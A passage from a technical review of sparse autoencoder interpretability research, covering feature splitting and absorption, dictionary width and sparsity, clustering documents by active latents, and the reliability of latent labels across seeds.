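Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They embedded about 90 million texts with each model and trained SAEs at nine widths, doubling from 512 to 131,072. The number of active latents rose with the width, from 32 to 64 and then 128.

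The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE should also exist in every larger one. The researchers matched latents one to one and counted a match if the cosine between two directions was at least 0.7. A latent persisted if it had a match at every larger width. In the last two columns, they retrained the smaller SAE with 128 active latents before comparing it with the same larger ones:

| Width | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, 128 active |
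|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs persisted, which suggests that larger dictionaries don't simply split every feature into smaller ones. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. Some missing matches are unrelated to width, since retraining an SAE with a different random seed also changes some of its latents.

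A cosine threshold of 0.7 is rather loose. In the pet example, the single broad direction has a cosine of 0.87 with pet + cat, so the two would count as a match even though the second latent ignores dogs. Comparing activations is more informative, because a latent that is active on only a third of the broad one's texts would normally fail. When a match required an activation correlation of at least 0.7, 59.7% of the latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE persisted, as did 66.4% in the Nemotron one. Since most latents still passed, the loose cosine threshold doesn't account for the result.

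Small dictionaries also contain mixed latents, which respond to several unrelated concepts. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films and toys. The widest SAE has separate latents for these. A user who chooses a small dictionary to get general concepts may therefore get some mixed latents as well.

A second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that occur often in both collections. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections, including one with Wikipedia material and one without. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched across pairs of collections. For principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Principal components are a weak baseline because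 small changes in the data can rotate two components that explain similar amounts of variation. The comparison still shows that similar data alone doesn't guarantee similar directions.

The third test looked for parent and child features in hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. For each category, such as words starting with "a" or cities in a given country, the researchers found the latent that best detected it and measured that latent's F1 score on new examples. At every level of all three hierarchies, one of the two widest SAEs had the highest average F1 score. These two were also the only SAEs with 128 active latents in the main experiment.

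The clearest example of a feature that disappears and returns is the latent for words that start with "a". This table shows the share of words with each two-letter prefix on which the best general latent was active in the Gemini SAEs:

| Width | Active latents allowed | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

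At the middle width, specific latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general latent on most of those words. At the largest width, the general latent covered them again, and the specific latents existed alongside it.

The widest SAE could also use four times as many latents per text, which weakens this apparently strong support for the theory. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared, so the general latent didn't need a wider dictionary to return. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents.

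A search for hierarchies in the widest Gemini SAE, without any prepared categories, found 114,762 pairs of parent and child latents. One chain runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane. A parent only had to be active in roughly 70% of the cases where its child was active, so the count shows that broad and specific latents coexist but doesn't rule out absorption in the remaining cases.

### How many latents should be active?

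A tight sparsity level encourages splitting and absorption under all the competing accounts. Peng and colleagues suspect this is why there are so many San Francisco latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent. They think Anthropic's penalty on activation was too strong for even 34 million latents to separate the shared location from the individual landmarks.

Chanin and colleagues found that in SAEs with few active latents, first-letter latents tended to be right when they activated but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents, they detected more of the right words but also activated on wrong ones. The best balance was about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as ideal settings, because the results also varied from letter to letter. They don't think adjusting width or sparsity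 is enough to eliminate absorption.

Too little sparsity might also cause splitting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes small networks trained on tasks with a limited number of meaningful features. With a moderate penalty on activation, the number of features the SAE found levelled off as the dictionary grew. The number kept rising when the penalty was very weak, apparently because the SAE was dividing real features into meaningless parts, and a very strong penalty made the features disappear. These networks had only 64 hidden neurons, so the exact settings don't carry over to language models, but the experiment is a reason not to relax sparsity indefinitely.

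In Peng and colleagues' theory, the ideal limit on active latents is K, the number of features active in a text, but nobody knows K for a real model. Related latents with similar directions may be a sign that the limit is too tight, because each contains part of the same parent. Among the Gemini latents for prefixes that start with "a", the median cosine was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 64 active, and 0.008 in one with 131,072 latents and 128 active. A user could check another group of related latents the same way, such as those for different kinds of politeness.

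### From embedding models to token-level SAEs

The strongest evidence for each view comes from a different kind of data. Chanin and colleagues and Bussmann and colleagues studied activations at individual tokens inside language models. Peng and colleagues studied finished text embeddings, with one vector per text, and suggest studying activations inside language models next. Most work on tone and style, including that of Jiang and colleagues, uses token-level SAEs.

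The Goodfire SAE that Jiang and colleagues used is very close in width and sparsity to the second-widest SAE that Peng and colleagues tested, which has 65,536 latents and 128 active. This similarity doesn't establish that the Goodfire SAE also keeps its broad features, because a token's activation vector has to represent spelling, grammar and formatting as well as meaning. K could therefore be larger for token activations, and the same limit could be too tight. The hierarchies in the embedding tests also concerned spelling, places and species rather than tone.

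It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a mistake. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a merged latent can describe a model correctly if the model itself merges the features. This matters to researchers who want to understand the model, but a general latent that misses apologies for late replies fails someone searching for apologies, even if it reflects the model perfectly.

For embedding models, the results of Peng and colleagues are good evidence that a wide dictionary needn't lose its broad features. For token-level SAEs, nested training has the better support, because Bussmann and colleagues found that it greatly reduced absorption across a wide range of sparsity levels.

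The absorption test used first letters, but researchers could run a similar comparison for tone. They would train standard and Matryoshka SAEs on the same token activations at several widths and sparsity levels, then test whether a general latent for apologies activates on many specific kinds of apology. If the general latent in the standard SAEs stopped missing specific kinds as the limit on active latents per token rose, the sparsity level would be the main problem. If it still missed them, a larger dictionary would need nested training or a similar method to keep its general latents active on specific cases.

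## How do dictionary width and latent selection set how fine the groups are?

A clustering of customer messages might have one group for apologies, or separate groups for apologies about late replies, wrong orders and missed appointments. Four settings affect which of these a user gets:

| Setting | Who chooses it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary width | Whoever trains the SAE | Which properties have a latent of their own |
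| Sparsity level | Whoever trains the SAE | Whether a broad latent and a specific one can be active together |
| Latents kept | The user | Which shared properties make two documents similar |
| Number of groups | The user | How many groups the algorithm returns |

Spectral clustering returns the number of groups the user asks for, whether the dictionary has 500 latents or 500,000. A wider dictionary can change which documents are grouped together, but it doesn't by itself produce more groups.

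### When one latent becomes two

Suppose two short maths solutions both mark their steps, one with "First" and the other with "Then". Their Jaccard similarity depends on which latents the dictionary has:

| Dictionary | Active on solution 1 | Active on solution 2 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad latent only | sequence words | sequence words | 1 |
| Specific latents only | "First" | "Then" | 0 |
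| Broad and specific | sequence words, "First" | sequence words, "Then" | 1/3 |

With only the specific latents, the two solutions are as different from each other as either is from a solution that uses "so". Adding the broad latent restores some of their similarity, but each solution then needs two active latents. If the sparsity level is too tight, the similarity could fall back to 0, even in a wide dictionary.

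The similarity also falls as each text activates more specific latents. If two texts share one broad latent and each has s specific latents that the other lacks, then

J = 1 / (1 + 2s)

This is 1/3 when s is 1 and 1/7 when s is 3. Even if a wide dictionary keeps every broad latent, as Peng and colleagues expect, the specific latents it adds can make two broadly similar texts look less alike.

Splitting also affects what happens when a user changes the number of groups. Suppose a collection has many solutions of four kinds, which use only "First", only "Then", only "so" or only "since":

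| Dictionary | Two groups requested | Four groups requested |
|---|---|---|
| Broad latents only | Sequence words; connectives | Two real groups, divided further at random |
| Specific latents only | Any division of the four kinds is equally good | One group for each word |
| Broad and specific | Sequence words; connectives | One group for each word |

Only the third dictionary gives sensible groups at both levels. With it, a user can get coarse groups by asking for two or fine groups by asking for four.

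### Merging and weighting

Merging "First" and "Then" into one entry raises the similarity of the two solutions back to 1, as merging grief and loneliness did for the sad tweets. But then no clustering can separate the two solutions, even if the user asks for four groups.

Weighting needs the broad latent to be present, but it can favour either level of detail. If the broad latent has weight w and each specific one has weight v, the weighted similarity of the two solutions is

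J_w = w / (w + 2v)

Giving the broad latent four times the weight of each specific latent raises the similarity from 1/3 to 2/3, which favours coarse groups. Giving each specific latent four times the weight of the broad one lowers the similarity from 1/3 to 1/9.

### Keeping broad or specific latents

Selection can produce several levels of detail from one dictionary. In their widest SAE for Gemini embeddings, Peng and colleagues found a latent for food, with latents for potatoes and cheese below it and latents for particular dishes and cheeses below those. The texts that activate the lowest level include questions about cooking hash browns, storing a baked potato and making cheddar. If every broader latent is active whenever it should be, the similarities are:

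| Latents kept | Hash browns and baked potato | Hash browns and cheddar |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 1 |
| Potatoes, cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Hash browns, baked potatoes, cheddar | 0 | 0 |
| All of them | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Keeping every level makes the two potato questions more similar to each other than to the cheddar question, so they can be clustered together. But this depends on the broad latents activating reliably. If the potato latent doesn't activate on the hash brown question, that question has a similarity of 0.25 to both of the others, which gives no basis for grouping it with the baked potato question rather than the cheddar question.

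The method that Jiang and colleagues use to select latents doesn't control how broad they are. A label for "sequence words" may be no closer to the user's phrase than a label for the word "First". Users have some control through their choice of phrase, since "sports" should select broader latents than "football" and "tennis". The usual hundred latents per phrase are 0.6% of a dictionary with 16,384 latents but 0.15% of one with 65,536. In the wider dictionary, near-duplicates of a single property could make up all hundred.

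A more direct way to control breadth is to select latents by how many documents activate them. In a collection of 1,000 documents, a latent active on 300 links 44,850 pairs of documents, while one active on ten links only 45. A user could drop the rarest latents to get a few broad groups, or the most common ones to get fine groups. Rarity is an imperfect guide, though, because a broad property can be rare in a particular collection.

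### Groups of uneven detail

Even with all four settings fixed, some groups can be much finer than others. Among the 50 groups of ChatbotArena prompts, one contains requests for poems in German and another contains "What is" questions in German, while a third combines questions and requests in Russian and Polish. This may be because German prompts are more common in the collection or because the dictionary has more latents for German. Asking for more groups might separate Russian from Polish, but it might just as easily divide the German prompts further.

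If one group is too broad, the user could instead cluster it separately, with latents chosen for that group. This adds detail within that group and leaves the others unchanged.

### Wider and narrower dictionaries for Gemma

The two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, grouped the artificial news paragraphs by different properties, with varying success. Each property in that test has at most four values, so the result shows that the narrower dictionary is wide enough for some coarse groups, but it doesn't show whether that dictionary can produce fine ones.

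Width made more difference when the task needed specific latents. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues looked for latents that are active more often in one collection than in another, for example in sarcastic chatbot answers than in ordinary ones. They identified the known differences better with the wider SAE, and attribute this to its more diverse labels.

In another experiment, they added ten texts with unusual combinations of properties to 990 documents from the Pile, to see whether they could discover which properties occurred together. Some of the added texts, for example, were in Croatian and full of emojis. They found some of the combinations with the wider SAE, along with a lot of noise, but none with the narrower one. None of the narrower SAE's labels contained the word "Croatian" or "Slavic", and Jiang and colleagues think missing latents probably explain the failure. A latent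 for Croatian could also exist under a vaguer label, such as one for foreign languages, but a user who selects latents by label wouldn't find it.

A missing latent makes fine groups harder to form but doesn't rule them out. If Croatian texts activate only a general latent for foreign languages, they will probably cluster with texts in other languages. But documents usually activate many latents, and a combination can be more specific than any one latent. Ten latents, each active or inactive, allow up to 1,024 combinations. A narrow dictionary might therefore separate Croatian from Hungarian through a mixture of latents for alphabets, places and names, even without a latent for Croatian.

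For property-based retrieval, Jiang and colleagues compared three widths for Gemma 2 2B (about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents) and two for the larger Gemma 2 9B (about 16,000 and 131,000). Results improved with both width and model size, but width mattered more. With about 16,000 latents, the two models performed about equally well. This is a reason to prefer a wider dictionary over a larger reader model when searching for specific properties. It is weaker evidence for clustering, because feature splitting can separate texts that a search would still find.

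### A dictionary small enough to be the clustering

The opposite approach is to make the dictionary so small that each latent is itself a group. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) did this to list the kinds of steps that reasoning models take. They collected 430,122 sentences of reasoning about 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over the tokens and gave the result to an SAE with 5 to 50 latents, of which three could be active.

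In this design, dictionary width sets the number of groups, and the sparsity level sets how many groups a sentence can belong to. Venhoff and colleagues chose a sparsity level of three because they assumed that most sentences have one to three functions. The design has no separate clustering step and no selection of latents.

To choose the width, they tried ten sizes at six layers of each of nine reasoning models. A language model named and described the categories, and another gave each set three scores:

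- **Consistency:** how accurately the descriptions let it tell a category's sentences from other sentences
- **Completeness:** how well the sentences fit the categories they had been given
- **Independence:** the share of pairs of categories that it considered distinct

The average of the three scores rose with the number of categories, but the gains slowed at around 10 to 20. For some models they slowed earlier, and Venhoff and colleagues finally used between 5 and 15 categories. These are the ten for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning:

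| Category | What its sentences do |
|---|---|
| Stating Background Knowledge | Give a fact, such as what an enzyme does |
| Outline Headings | Label a part of the answer |
| Performing Calculation Steps | Introduce or carry out an operation |
| Calculation Steps | Work out numbers or expressions |
| Listing Given Data | Repeat values from the question |
| Recalling Standard Equations | State a known formula |
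| Conclusion Statements | Give a result |
| Issue Spotting | Identify the legal questions in a case |
| Stepwise Analysis | Announce what to examine next |
| Conceptual Elaboration | Explain how something works or what it causes |

Most of these describe a role that a sentence can play in any subject, so the method found groups that clustering by topic would probably miss. However, two of the ten concern calculation and "Issue Spotting" applies only to law, so even a very small dictionary can split one activity in two and mix roles with subjects.

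The category names may also make the groups seem more about reasoning than they are, because the language model was instructed to look for each group's cognitive function. Venhoff and colleagues had a person name 15 categories for the same model without seeing the language model's names. Eight of the person's names fully matched the language model's, six partly matched and one didn't match. Where the names differed, the person tended to describe the subject matter. For example, the person named one category "Calculate physical properties", while the language model named it "Applying Known Formulas".

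The score for independence is also lenient towards large dictionaries. Suppose every one of n categories has exactly one near-duplicate. The share of pairs that are near-duplicates is then

1 / (n − 1)

This is 11% for ten categories and 2% for 50, so independence would rise from 89% to 98% even though every category still had a duplicate. The rise in the average score is therefore weak evidence that larger dictionaries find more distinct kinds of reasoning. Choosing the point where gains slow avoids some of this problem but leaves the exact number of categories to judgment.

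Small dictionaries seem to give repeatable groups. Venhoff and colleagues trained a 15-latent SAE five times from different random starting points, and on average 93% of the latents in one run had a match in another. But the test may have been too easy. They counted two latents as a match when their directions had a cosine above 0.7, yet they mention that different latents within the same SAE usually had cosines near 1. If that was true of this SAE, many latents could have been matched with the wrong ones.

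These categories apply to individual sentences. To group whole solutions, a user could calculate the share of each solution's sentences in each category and cluster the solutions by those shares. The groups might separate solutions that are mostly calculation from those that are mostly explanation. They couldn't separate two kinds of explanation unless the dictionary had a category for each.

### Broad latents and shrinking clusters

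With the small dictionaries, finer groups replace broader ones as the number of latents grows. Among much larger dictionaries, however, Peng and colleagues found that wider SAEs had about as many common latents as narrower ones, along with a longer tail of rare ones. They measured how common a latent was by the share of about 90 million texts on which its activation exceeded the median for that SAE.

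For comparison, they used k-means to divide the same dense embeddings into between 512 and 131,072 clusters. The average cluster must get smaller as the number of clusters grows, because every text belongs to exactly one cluster. With the Gemini embeddings, the average falls from about 175,000 texts with 512 clusters to 685 with 131,072.

Latents can stay common because they overlap. The shares of all the k-means clusters add up to 1, so at most ten clusters can each contain 10% of the texts. When k latents are active on each text and only activations above the median count, the latents' shares can add up to k/2. For k = 128, that sum is 64, so up to 640 latents can each cover 10% of the texts.

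Overlap allows broad latents to survive but doesn't guarantee it, so the finding is informative. However, Peng and colleagues warn that width and sparsity partly determine the pattern. The latents in an SAE of width m have an average share of at most k/(2m), so widening the dictionary without raising k in proportion must eventually add rare latents. Peng and colleagues treat the result as consistent with their recovery principle, not as proof of it.

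The comparison is also between latents and clusters, not between two ways of clustering documents. If a user clusters SAE embeddings into more groups, those groups also get smaller on average, but the broad latents remain in the embeddings and can link related documents when the user asks for fewer groups. Dense embeddings can support several levels of detail too, for example through hierarchical clustering, which merges small groups into larger ones. The advantage of latents is that one message can count as both an apology and a formal letter, whereas in a hierarchy it has to go under only one.

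### Testing width on its own

None of these studies measured how width alone affects how fine document groups are. Jiang and colleagues clustered documents at two widths, but only into a few known categories. Venhoff and colleagues changed the width and the number of groups together. Peng and colleagues came closest. They compared five widths with 128 active latents each, but they measured how common the latents were and didn't use them to group documents.

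A direct test would need texts that fall into both broad and specific categories. Researchers could collect apologies, thanks and refusals, with four specific kinds of each, and have every kind cover the same subjects evenly. They would train SAEs of several widths on the same activations, using the same sparsity level and several random starting points. The same language model would label the latents of every SAE.

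For each SAE, the researchers would cluster the documents into three groups and then into 12. They could compare each result with the known categories using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree on which pairs of documents belong together. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random groups. If widening the dictionary only splits broad latents into narrower ones, agreement should fall for the three broad categories and rise for the 12 specific ones. If wide dictionaries also keep their broad latents, agreement should not fall for either. Repeating the test at several sparsity levels would show whether any loss of broad groups came from the width or from too few active latents.

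The researchers could also measure how fine the groups are without choosing a number of groups. The graph Laplacian used in spectral clustering has one zero eigenvalue for each set of documents with no links to the rest. In the example with four kinds of solution, it would have four zero eigenvalues with only the specific latents, and two with either dictionary that has the broad ones. Real collections rarely divide so cleanly, so the researchers would count eigenvalues close to zero instead. If that count rose with dictionary width while everything else stayed the same, wider dictionaries would be producing finer groups.

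## How reliable are the latents and their labels?

The clusters and searches in earlier sections depend on latents matching their labels. A label can describe the wrong property, or the label can be right but the latent can still fail to activate on some texts with that property.

### Wrong labels and missed cases

A misleading label can lead someone to choose the wrong latents. Jiang and colleagues changed one latent's label from nature descriptions to personification. With the old label, someone filtering the OpenAI models' responses for nature writing would have kept this latent, which could have linked a story about a storm to one about a sighing armchair. They would probably have left it out when filtering for personification.

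To see what each fault does to a filtered embedding, suppose a user keeps a single latent labelled "hedging". Here are four invented messages and three versions of that latent:

| Message | Accurate latent | Latent that really tracks medical advice | Latent that misses some hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perhaps take an aspirin" | active | active | active |
| "Perhaps try another cable" | active | inactive | active |
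| "It might be the battery" | active | inactive | inactive |
| "Take two tablets a day" | inactive | active | inactive |

The two medical messages match on the mislabelled latent, so the embedding groups messages by subject again despite the filter. Because the other latent is incomplete, nothing links the battery message to the other hedged ones.

Precision is the share of texts activating a latent that really have the property, and recall is the share of texts with the property that activate it. The F1 score combines them:

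F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The mislabelled latent has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.4. The incomplete one has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8.

### How well do the labels fit?

Jiang and colleagues measured F1 on 1,000 texts from each of three collections: the Pile, biology abstracts and GPT-5's responses to ChatbotArena prompts. For each collection, they picked 100 random latents that were active on more than 10% of the texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which texts had the property described by each label, and Jiang and colleagues compared its answers with the texts that activated the latent. They did this for the SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, once with new labels and once with Goodfire's.

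The fresh labels came from texts in the collection under study. With these labels, the 70B model's latents had a clearly higher median F1 than the 8B model's only on the GPT-5 responses, which resemble the chats that both SAEs were trained on.

With Goodfire's labels, the 70B model's scores had a similar distribution in all three collections. The 8B model's scores were also fairly stable but varied more from latent to latent. So labels written for chat data don't seem to fail badly on abstracts or web documents, at least for common latents. Jiang and colleagues conclude that raising F1 will take more fundamental changes to SAEs than using a larger reader model.

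Choosing common latents makes high scores easier to reach. If a latent is active on a share p of texts, and an unrelated property occurs in a share q, the expected precision is q and the expected recall is p. F1 is then about 2pq/(p + q), or 0.1 when both shares are 10% and 0.6 when both are 60%. A label that scores 0.6 may therefore be good if its latent is rare but worthless if the latent is very common. The judge's mistakes lower the score, even if the latent and its label are both right.

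Goodfire removed about 30% of the latents from the 8B SAE as harmful, compared with 3.5% from the 70B SAE, so the 8B SAE is probably worse for finding abusive messages. The 70B removals amount to about 2,300 latents, which could account for a little over half of that SAE's 4,015 unlabeled latents.

Some labels describe the setting in which a property appears more than the property itself. Jiang and colleagues had a model answer ordinary chat prompts in an "organized" style, as a list of questions and answers. One of the latents that best distinguished these answers was labelled question-and-answer transitions "in educational content". The latent detected the format, but a user who wanted organised writing might not choose it based on that label.

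A matching label doesn't guarantee good results either, as the search for sexually explicit text showed. The search for prompts that ask open-ended philosophical questions also did badly, although its top latent was labelled "Fundamental philosophical or existential questions being posed". Its average precision was 0.114, against 0.577 for the dense embedding with example phrases. The label could be wrong, the latent could miss many such prompts, or other latents in the weighted sum could have pushed the right prompts down. We can't tell which from the label alone.

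### How many cases does a latent miss?

The texts that activate a latent don't show which similar texts fail to activate it. To measure this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had GPT-4.1-mini read 15 short texts that activated a latent and write ten more like them. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it. They left out the latent's label because, in early trials, including it made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. The apparent reason was that some labels were too general.

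Of 2,061 latents tested from a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 had very good interpretability scores. Of those, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 (2%) that were active on no more than a fifth. A clear label is therefore usually a good sign, but the latent may still fail to activate on half or more of the texts where it should.

The low scores don't seem to come from badly written texts. People rated some of the texts without knowing which had activated the latent. They judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate it indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

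The true share of insensitive latents could be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were too rare to supply 15 examples and latents that often stopped activating when their examples were shortened. For the SAEs with a million latents, these exclusions removed 79% of the sample. They also found that wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity across seven designs. Feature absorption is one possible cause, but their test counts any missed case, whatever the cause.

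A long document gives a latent more chances to activate, but this helps only if its misses are independent. If they are, a latent with a 50% chance of activating on each apology will be active on 87.5% of letters with three apologies. But a latent that always misses apologies for late replies will be inactive on a letter whose three apologies are all for late replies.

### Training again from another random start

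An SAE starts with random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

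Two SAEs for the small language model Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose also trained nine SAEs for Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Agreement between seeds fell when Paulo and Belrose widened the dictionary or allowed more latents to be active, and rose with longer training. The first two changes also helped broad latents return in Peng and colleagues' tests, so a dictionary with a good range of broad and specific latents may be harder to reproduce exactly. SAEs trained with a penalty on activation agreed more than those that keep the k largest latents. Goodfire's SAE uses a variant of the k-largest method, so its latents may also depend a good deal on the seed, but Paulo and Belrose didn't test that variant.

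A latent that appears with only one seed can still be interpretable. The label for one such latent in Pythia described abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and it scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the latent was active. The matched latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with this one, and its label described characters inside longer words. Latents shared by more seeds had better labels on average, but the labels of many unshared latents also scored well.

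Seed dependence is therefore a weak reason to distrust a latent that passes a direct test. It gives more reason to be cautious about interpreting a missing latent. If an SAE has no latent for Croatian, another seed might produce one, and the reader model may still represent Croatian well.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable latents have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms, such as particular strings of characters. Together, however, they can cover the same part of the activation space in every run, even though each run divides it up differently.

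For example, one SAE might cover a three-dimensional space with latents along its three axes, and another might use these directions:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3

The latents within each set are at right angles to each other, and both sets span the same space. But the highest cosine between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is 2/3, so none would count as shared.

This affects clustering more than it affects reconstruction. Binarising the activations gives a rare latent that contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction the same weight in a Jaccard similarity as one that recurs with every seed.

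### When the whole set changes

Jaccard clustering compares sets of active latents, so it also needs similar texts to activate similar sets. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this by adding adjectives to nouns in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "This is a yellow shovel" should keep the latents that "shovel" activates in "This is a shovel" and perhaps add some for yellow. They used 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each and compared only the latents active on the noun itself.

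Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents became inactive. The loss was greater with more adjectives and in deeper layers, and the first adjective usually had the largest effect. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the loss was similar in Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption.

Losses of this size can greatly reduce Jaccard similarity. Suppose an adjective removes a share r of the noun's latents and adds equally many new ones. The similarity between the noun alone and the noun with the adjective is then

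J = (1 − r) / (1 + r)

If two different adjectives each remove a share r independently and add different latents, the similarity between the two phrases is

J = (1 − r)² / (2 − (1 − r)²)

| Share lost | Noun and phrase | Two phrases with the same noun |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 40% | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Real losses probably overlap, which would make the last column too low. Still, the column shows why instability matters more for clustering than for reading one latent. A user interested in tools can check whether one tool latent is active on both phrases and ignore everything else that changed. Jaccard similarity falls with every latent that is active on only one of the phrases, whatever that latent represents.

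In SAEs that always keep exactly k latents active, such as those O'Neill and colleagues trained on scientific abstracts, each newly active latent must replace another, so some loss is unavoidable. Goodfire's design instead limits the average number of active latents over many tokens, so the number can vary from token to token. Bolik and colleagues leave open whether SAEs with this kind of limit are more stable.

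Whole documents should also be more stable than single nouns, because a latent that becomes inactive on one token may still be active on another. Filtering the latents reduces this stability. If only five selected latents are active on a document, losing two changes its similarities much more than losing two out of a thousand.

Bolik and colleagues also clustered words such as "hawk" and "penguin" to see whether they would recover human categories such as birds. They compared the Jaccard similarity of SAE sets with the cosine similarity of the language model's own activations. The scores below are for the best layer, where 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories and 0 is chance. Ranges cover different SAEs for the same model:

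| Language model | Model activations | SAE sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.379–0.463 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.391–0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.367–0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.357–0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.271–0.444 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.295–0.297 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.304 | 0.217–0.218 |

The SAE sets recovered real structure, but usually less than the activations they came from. Neither the sets nor the activations matched people's views of which members of a category are most typical, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. Readable latents therefore don't automatically produce groups that people recognise. The test used subject categories and unfiltered latents, so it doesn't rule out an advantage for filtered latents in clustering by tone.

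### Matching tokens instead of documents

To find similar passages in the Pile, Bolik and colleagues used a similarity that keeps the tokens separate. They worried that combining the latents of every token would produce very large sets and hide which words made two texts similar. For each token in one text, their method finds the token in the other text that shares the most active latents with it, and then averages these counts:

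M(u, v) = (1/T) Σₜ maxₗ |A(u, t) ∩ A(v, l)|

T is the number of tokens in text u, and A(u, t) is the set of latents active on token t of that text. The final similarity is the average of M(u, v) and M(v, u).

Here are two invented texts with two tokens each:

| Text | Latents on token 1 | Latents on token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | question, polite | refund |
| B | question | polite, refund |

Combining the tokens gives both texts the same three latents, so their Jaccard similarity is 1. Under token matching, the two texts score 1 because each token shares at most one latent with any token in the other text, while either text compared with itself scores 1.5. Token matching therefore distinguishes A, where "polite" goes with the question, from B, where it goes with the refund.

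Bolik and colleagues applied this to 30,000 snippets of up to 100 characters and found coherent groups, such as news about political conferences. Another group contained entries that list the possible meanings of a name. The strongest matches in that group were between the names, even though the names were all different and every entry contained the phrase "may refer to". This suggests that token matching can capture a word's role as well as its meaning.

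They only inspected these groups by eye, and didn't test whether token matching recovers known categories better than Jaccard similarity. Token matching can't restore latents that have become inactive, and it favours tokens with many active latents because it uses counts instead of proportions. It also needs far more computation for long texts. Comparing two documents of 1,000 tokens takes a million token comparisons, so clustering 1,000 such documents would take about 500 billion.

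A user could combine token matching with targeted clustering by keeping only the selected latents on each token. Most tokens would then have no latents left, so the average should probably include only tokens with at least one.

### Checking latents before relying on them

The first check is to relabel the latents using texts from the user's own collection. The toolkit *interp_embed* can have a language model write labels for an SAE that lacks them. The user should then test each important label on texts that the labelling model hasn't seen, as Jiang and colleagues did.

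Reading the texts that activate a latent helps catch a wrong label. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, has pages of examples for Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B SAE and lets users test a latent on their own text. For a binarised embedding, the sample of texts should include weak activations as well as strong ones.

Finding the cases a latent misses takes a more deliberate search. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are apologies, and a latent activates on 25 of the apologies and no other messages. The other 25 apologies are among the 975 messages that don't activate the latent, so a user who reads 20 of those 975 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none. The user could search more efficiently by finding apologies another way, such as a dense search with example phrases, and checking how many activate the latent. The user could also write new examples, as Tian and colleagues did.

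Repeating the analysis with another SAE tests whether the result depends on one dictionary. The best comparison uses an SAE trained with a different seed but the same reader model, training data and settings. If none is available, an alternative is one of the many public SAEs that *interp_embed* accepts through the SAELens library. Agreement between SAEs on different models would be good evidence that a grouping is robust, but disagreement could come from the model, the training data or the labels as well as the seed.

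Paulo and Belrose also warn that two SAEs from Gemma Scope may agree more than independently trained SAEs would, because Google DeepMind started every SAE in that public collection from the same seed. Jiang and colleagues used Gemma SAEs from this collection in their tests.

For clustering, comparing the groups, for example with the adjusted Rand index, is more useful than requiring the latents to match, because two SAEs can divide up hedging differently and still put the same messages together. To compare the latents as well, it helps to remove inactive ones first, since a latent that collapsed during training provides no evidence of whether two SAEs learned the same features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) keeps only latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

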